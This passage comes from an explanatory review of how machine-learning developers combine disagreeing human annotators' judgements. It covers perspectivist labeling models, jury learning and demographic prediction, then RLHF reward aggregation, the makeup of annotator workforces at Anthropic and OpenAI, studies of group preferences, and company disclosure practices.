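A second method, from Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022), predicts each annotator's labels separately. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) describes it as a network in which all annotators share the part that turns text into numbers, and each has a separate output layer, or "head". For the example post, training pushes the heads for A, B and C towards "offensive" and those for D and E towards "harmless". The heads of people who didn't label the post don't change, while the shared part learns from all five answers. For a new post, each head predicts its annotator's label,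 and the developer can keep the predictions separate or combine them by vote.

If the model had learned the labels perfectly, a vote of the five heads would still label the example post "offensive", but the developer could also see the two dissenting predictions and which annotators they represent. According to Frenda and colleagues' survey, Davani and colleagues found that this approach performed better than training on merged labels and gave better estimates of uncertainty. But each head needs enough labels from its annotator, and many crowdworkers provide only a few. Other models represent each annotator by a short list of numbers, which lets them share information between annotators with similar habits.

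Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) proposed a third method, jury learning. They trained a model to predict each annotator's vote from the text and the annotator's identity and demographics. The operator then specifies the jury's makeup, the software draws annotators who match it, and their predicted votes determine the result.

Suppose the example post is in African American English, D and E speak the dialect and the others don't, and the model predicts the same split between speakers and non-speakers among other annotators. A jury with two speakers calls the post offensive by three votes to two. If the operator gives speakers a third seat, the jury calls it harmless by the same margin. Someone has to justify the allocation of seats, and data alone can't do that. An ordinary majority vote involves a similar choice, but it leaves the seats to whoever accepts the task.

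The best method depends partly on why people disagree. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (Yung, Ignatev and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods for predicting how people judge the relation between two sentences when no word such as "because" connects them, a task where the text is hard and values play little part. The model trained on distributions predicted the split among the 17 possible answers best on all four measures. The model with separate heads predicted individuals' answers correctly only 10% of the time, compared with 28% for a model trained on majority labels and 44% for one that represented each annotator by a list of numbers. Yung and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to people answering inconsistently when the text was demanding, which leaves little for a model of an individual to learn.

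### Do demographics predict a person's label?

Jury learning assumes that demographics help predict how someone will vote. A difference between group averages doesn't guarantee this. If 40% of one group and 20% of another find a post offensive, the best guess for any individual in either group is still "not offensive". Inferring a person's view from a group average is called the ecological fallacy.

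Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption with a model that predicted individual annotators' toxicity labels. They added a layer for each demographic group, using one attribute at a time, such as age. According to Zhang and Çöltekin, the model did no better than one without group layers or one with layers for randomly assigned groups.

Zhang and Çöltekin reached the opposite conclusion, partly on the same toxicity dataset, by combining several attributes, including education, politics, age, gender and race. They argue that the earlier model had too few labels per person to learn from. Their model adjusts how it represents annotators' demographics so that people who label posts alike have similar representations. The table compares it with a model that saw only the text, using three programs to turn the text into numbers. The F1 scores run from 0 to 1 and combine the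 share of the model's flagged posts that the annotator also flagged with the share of the annotator's flagged posts that the model found.

| Text encoder | Hate speech, text only | Hate speech, with demographics | Toxicity, text only | Toxicity, with demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 0.415 | 0.725 | 0.486 | 0.645 |
| BERT | 0.698 | 0.708 | 0.593 | 0.629 |
| RoBERTa | 0.702 | 0.710 | 0.613 | 0.645 |

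The large gain in the first row comes mostly from a poor text-only model. Labelling every post hateful would score about 0.60, and labelling every post toxic would score about 0.62. With the other two encoders, the gain for hate speech is only about 0.01, which is less than the variation between training runs. The gain for toxicity is around 0.03.

Even those gains may not come from demographics. The text-only model learned from majority labels, while the other learned from individual ones, so the difference in labels could explain some of the improvement. Nearly every annotator in the hate speech test had also labelled posts in the training data, and a combination of so many attributes may match only one person or a handful. The model could then be learning how individuals label and using their demographics to identify them. Testing it on annotators who weren't in the training data would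 help settle this.

In Zhang and Çöltekin's model, annotators with similar representations had the same education level 2.6 to 2.9 times as often as chance would predict, but were the same race only 1.2 to 1.4 times as often. The lower ratio doesn't show that race matters less, because most of the annotators were white. In one of the two datasets, two annotators picked at random would be the same race 69% of the time, so the ratio for race could not have exceeded about 1.5.

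Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, studied Reddit users rather than crowdworkers. They predicted users' verdicts on a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. With no information about the user, the model's F1 score was 56.0 out of 100. Adding comments in which users mentioned their age, gender or another identity raised it to 58.6, a larger gain than from comments about their attitudes, experiences or relationships. Using the five past comments most similar to the new case, whether or not they mentioned identity, raised it to 62.6. People's past comments on similar situations seem to predict their verdicts better than their identity does, though the model's best accuracy was only 71.4% and about 70% of all verdicts were "not at fault".

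Giving a language model a person's demographic description does not reliably make it label as that person would. In *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 2, a model from 2023, to label tweets about Brexit as each of six people. The personas agreed with one another far more than the human annotators had, with chance-corrected agreement of at least 0.58 compared with 0.35. Newer models may do better.

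### Whose views the models miss

Perspectivists want to preserve minority views, but their models are least accurate for the annotators who hold them. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) measured how well 15 algorithms predicted each annotator's ratings in 46 English datasets. They scored each annotator's disagreement by how often others had given a different answer to the same item. For each standard deviation increase in disagreement, the squared error rose by 0.025 of the squared rating range (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033). On a scale from 0 to 100, that would raise a typical error from 20 points to about 25.

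The number of ratings an annotator had provided made no significant difference, so collecting more labels from dissenters may not be enough to close the gap. However, the study only observed correlations and didn't test this by adding or removing data.

These dissenters have unusual opinions but may not belong to a demographic minority. Some may be careless, and no algorithm can predict random answers. The study could not separate careless annotators from sincere ones, so it may overstate how poorly models predict sincere minority views. It also doesn't show that dissenters would be better represented by a gold label, which misstates their opinions whenever they are outvoted.

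The finding matters most where predicted votes replace real ones, as in jury learning. Lowmanstone and colleagues did not test that method, but if the same pattern holds there, an operator could reserve seats for people with minority views and still get predicted votes that lean towards the majority's opinion. Asking some of those people directly, at least about disputed posts, would show how often that happens.

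## Whose judgements does a chatbot learn from human feedback?

Chatbot developers also have to combine the judgements of people who disagree. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators choose between two answers, and a program called a reward model learns to predict their choices. The developers then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Recent experiments suggest that using different annotators changes the trained chatbot, although the most direct test found a small effect.

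### How comparisons become rewards

A reward model reads a question and an answer *x* and gives the answer a number, *r*(*x*), called its reward. It predicts people's choice between two answers from the difference in reward:

P(*x* preferred to *y*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*)))

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, as it does with split votes, so if many annotators compare the same two answers, the predicted probability that *x* is chosen moves towards the share of annotators who chose it.

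Suppose that group A prefers *x* to *y* 70% of the time and group B does so 10% of the time. If A supplies 80% of the comparisons, *x* wins 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 58% of them, and its reward ends up ln(0.58 / 0.42) = 0.32 higher than that of *y*. If each group supplies half, *x* wins only 40%, and its reward ends up 0.41 lower. Each group's preferences are the same in both cases, but the training now pushes the chatbot towards *y*. This happens whenever A's share of the comparisons is below two thirds.

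The reward model in this example is trained without any information that there are two groups. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls such missing information "hidden context" and proves that standard RLHF then combines preferences by a voting rule called Borda count, which ranks each answer by how often it beats all the others. The result can differ from the majority's first choice. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers *x*, *y*, *z*, and 40% rank them *y*, *z*, *x*. Most annotators prefer *x* to *y*, but if they compare every pair equally often, *y* wins 70% of its comparisons and *x* wins 60%, so *y* gets the higher reward. The larger group could prevent this by pretending to like *y* least, so annotators have an incentive to misreport their preferences, as the paper notes.

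### The people who taught Anthropic's early assistant

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, relied heavily on MTurk for its early research. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had workers chat with a language model that offered two replies at each turn. In the helpfulness task, workers chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the red-teaming task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. The team collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmfulness.

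The researchers began with MTurk workers in the United States who held Amazon's "Masters" qualification. They then reviewed the roughly 20 most prolific workers, who had produced about 80% of the data so far, and kept those whose conversations were varied and sophisticated. These workers and others hired through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, formed a "select" group of around 30 who received the high-priority tasks. The other workers mostly did red-teaming, so a few dozen people probably supplied most of the helpfulness comparisons. MTurk workers accounted for about 80% of the data overall.

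Bai and colleagues largely let workers use their own ideas of "helpful" and "harmful", so the labels mostly reflect the workers' opinions. The researchers gave some guidance, for example that "lying isn't helpful" and that the assistant should politely refuse to help with illegal acts. They also discussed difficult cases with the select group.

In a sample of about 320 comparisons, workers and Anthropic's researchers chose the same reply about 63% of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so the chance-corrected agreement is about 0.26. Different values could explain some of the disagreement, but so could haste or two replies of similar quality. Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. This suggests that some of the disagreement was random, because a model trained on many people's choices averages out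 their mistakes.

The table compares Anthropic's workers with the annotators who trained OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

| | Anthropic, general workers (n = 115) | Anthropic, select workers (n = 28) | OpenAI annotators (n = 19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 81.7% | 67.9% | 31.6% |
| Black | 8.7% | 3.6% | 10.5% |
| Asian | 2.6% | 10.7% | 52.6% Southeast Asian, 5.3% East Asian |
| Under 35 | 25.2% | 46.4% | 73.7% |
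| College degree or higher | 64.3% | 71.4% | 89.5% |

The 3.6% represents one person. Bai and colleagues did not test whether the workers' demographics changed the model. Their survey was anonymous, so they could not have linked workers' answers to their choices. The published results include nothing on politics or religion.

Anthropic's separate red-teaming study had the same limitation. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, recruited 307 of their 324 workers through MTurk, and about 50 people made roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks. The researchers state that anonymity prevented them from examining the effect of demographics. Their survey of 115 workers has the same figures as the survey in the first column above, so it is not independent evidence about the workforce.

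### OpenAI's annotators

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. To choose annotators, OpenAI had candidates judge sensitive text and rank answers, and favoured those who agreed with its researchers at least 75% of the time. Like an answer key on MTurk, this test can exclude careful people whose views differ from the researchers'. The paper acknowledges that the model learned the researchers' preferences as well as the annotators', because the researchers wrote the instructions.

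OpenAI's annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To test whether the reward model had learned only the preferences of particular people, the researchers divided the annotators into five groups, trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. The model correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by annotators in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by annotators in the held-out group. The small drop is evidence against a strong effect of which annotators supplied the training labels. However, the held-out annotators came from the same screened team, so the test did not measure how well the model would predict the choices of a different population.

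A small group also dominated the data for *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI model that answered questions by searching the web. Five of its 56 contractors provided about half of the data. As on MTurk, a demographic table therefore describes the pool of annotators better than it describes the data.

### Do groups prefer different answers?

Studying group differences requires data that links each choice to a person's background. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) provides such data for 1,500 crowdworkers, whom the researchers encouraged to discuss controversial and value-laden subjects. *PRISM-X* (2026) reports that the participants came from 75 countries and first wrote down their values and how they wanted an AI system to behave. They then asked up to four language models a question of their own and rated each answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The British and American participants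 include samples of 300 people who match the census on age, gender and ethnicity.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a larger study funded by Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among answers that language models had generated to everyday questions. The researchers curated most of the answers to express a range of values, such as religious tradition and secular reasoning. People within every country differed widely in the values they preferred. By contrast, 21 language models answering in English almost always expressed secular values and an emphasis on individual autonomy, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. The gap between people and models may be narrower in ordinary use, because the researchers curated the answers to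 bring out differences in values. The study also measured how much individuals vary, which does not show that race, age or politics predicts their choices.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) compared groups directly. The researchers work for the recruitment platform Prolific, and 23,404 of its American and British participants each chatted with two anonymous models at once and picked a winner. The 28 models' ranks within an age group differed from their overall ranks by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. A model from the French company Mistral came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those over 55. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically tied, so some of these shifts are probably noise. When asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, participants declared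 a tie 65% of the time, perhaps because most everyday conversations don't raise questions on which people's values lead them to different choices.

Other studies have found little or no difference between groups:

- *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) collected about 23,000 judgements of what someone should do in various situations. People of different nationalities, ages and genders chose actions that express a given trait at similar rates. Groups with the same overall rate could still disagree about particular situations.
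- *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which tested marketing ideas, found that people aged 25 to 64 rated models much alike. But most of the models' scores lay within 0.15 of the average, and by the formula above an advantage of 0.15 means winning 54% of the time. Since these participants found the models nearly equal, there was little for their age groups to disagree about.

Across these studies, groups disagree much more when the answers offered express different values than when the answers differ mainly in quality.

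### Training models on different groups' feedback

Differences between groups' preferences matter for chatbots only if they persist after training. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* by training separate models on different groups' ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who rated answers to questions about gender for toxicity, emotional awareness and other qualities. For each comparison, such as women against men, the researchers used an equal number of ratings from both groups and repeated the training on seven language models. They trained the models with direct preference optimisation, which uses people's preferences without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, then scored the results.

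Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 (about five percentage points) higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. Those trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. All three differences were statistically significant, but none extended to the other quality. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings did not significantly change emotional awareness.

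Training on everybody's ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242 compared with no training, about seven times the gender difference. How the researchers merged disagreements also mattered more than gender. A majority vote reduced toxicity by 0.158, and using only unanimous ratings reduced it by 0.039, partly because participants were unanimous about only around 15% of the answers. Averaging the ratings reduced it by 0.229, nearly as much as keeping them all. An average still gives each answer a single score, so the benefit came more from counting the minority's ratings than from preserving individual views.

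These scores do not show that one group gives better feedback. Conservative and Black participants had rated answers as more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants did, so they may have rewarded styles that GPT-4o-mini doesn't rate as aware. People within each group also disagreed a good deal, with chance-corrected agreement on toxicity between 0.33 and 0.44.

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) asked whether a representative set of annotators produces a different model. They drew a panel of 145 people by lottery from PRISM's participants, with quotas that matched American adults on seven characteristics, including ethnicity, religion and education. They trained one version of Meta's Llama model on the panel's preferences and another on the preferences of all 1,394 available participants. GPT-5.2 then judged both models'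 answers by 75 principles that a separate sample of Americans had helped to write, and it preferred the panel-trained model's answers 61.8% of the time.

Representativeness may not explain why the panel's model ranked first. The researchers also trained a model on everyone's preferences, weighting each person by their chance of selection for the panel. Averaged over many lotteries, this amounts to the same training objective, yet the weighted model beat the unweighted one only 52.0% of the time. The 145 panellists supplied a tenth as much data, so the model went through each of their comparisons about 20 times, compared with twice for the full set. Sana and colleagues shortened the training to check whether this repetition explained the result, and the panel's model still ranked first. But none of the five models they compared was trained on a random panel of the same size, so the comparison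 doesn't show how much the quotas contributed. Only 56 of the 145 panellists took part from the United States, so the panel matched Americans' demographics better than it could match their opinions.

### Ways to choose whose judgements count

The most obvious response is to recruit representative annotators. This stops a developer from giving extra weight to whichever group accepts the work, but a single reward still favours some people's preferences over others'. In the two-group example, *y* gets the higher reward when the groups are equally represented, although members of group A usually prefer *x*.

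Zhang and colleagues also object that diverse annotators cannot teach a model diverse values if the answers they choose between are all alike. When the researchers sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included one that expressed traditional values. Asking the model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. Standard training methods could not teach a model traditional preferences from PRISM's original answers, despite its diverse participants, but worked much better with the more varied answers. Meta used this approach to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries.

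Developers can also build reward models that preserve disagreement among annotators. *Distributional Preference Learning* proposes estimating a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one number, to distinguish a divisive answer from one that everybody finds mediocre. In tests on chatbots, this made the models harder to trick into harmful replies. Developers still have to decide what to do with divisive answers. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that existing reward models matched several demographic groups poorly, and that prompting them to adopt a particular group's views did not solve the problem.

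*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) objects that many annotators have no stable preference for a model to preserve. Someone who must choose between two answers will pick one, even if they would pick the other tomorrow. The paper recommends checking which choices reflect real preferences before deciding how to combine or personalise them. Anthropic's data, with its 63% agreement, could include many choices that don't, but nobody can tell how many from single judgements.

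Another approach is to ask the public for principles instead of judgements of particular answers. The 75 principles in Sana and colleagues' test came from a project by Huang and colleagues (2024), in which about 1,000 American adults proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. People can debate written principles openly, whereas a reward model's rules are hidden in its parameters. But each person voted about 38 times on average, so most saw only a small share of the statements. People who agree on a principle such as respect for all cultures may also still disagree about what it requires in a given conversation.

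In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, developers write a set of principles and an AI model uses them to judge answers, taking over some of the work of human annotators. The method is cheaper than hiring people for every comparison, and outsiders can read and criticise the principles if the company publishes them. It also moves the choice of values from annotators to whoever writes the principles. Ali and colleagues object that fixing the principles in advance avoids human disagreement instead of resolving it, and risks imposing a narrow set of values. The judging model also influences the results, because how it interprets words such as "harmful" depends on the text and feedback it was trained on.

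### What AI companies disclose

Written principles have not replaced human feedback. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on the model's training and safety, mentions both the model's "constitution" and crowdworkers. ConductAtlas, a website that compares companies' policies, reproduces the passage on workers. In it, Anthropic says that people hired through "data work platforms" choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour, and that it works only with platforms committed to fair pay. The passage does not name the platforms or give the workers' number, countries or demographics, whereas Anthropic's 2022 papers reported most of these details.

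*Decoding Alignment* (2025) examined what developers in the wider industry had published about their annotators. In its 2023 report on its Gemini models, Google said it had considered diversity of gender presentation, age and ethnicity for "certain" data, but did not make clear whether that included preference comparisons. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on how much they disclose and found that training data was among the areas where they were most secretive. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Changes to the criteria and the list of companies account for some of the fall, but most companies that appeared in both years also scored lower.

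This secrecy limits what outsiders can test. Sana and colleagues could reweight PRISM's participants because the dataset records their backgrounds. The researchers note that few public preference datasets do this. For a commercial chatbot, only the developer could run the same experiment, and only if it had recorded its annotators' backgrounds.
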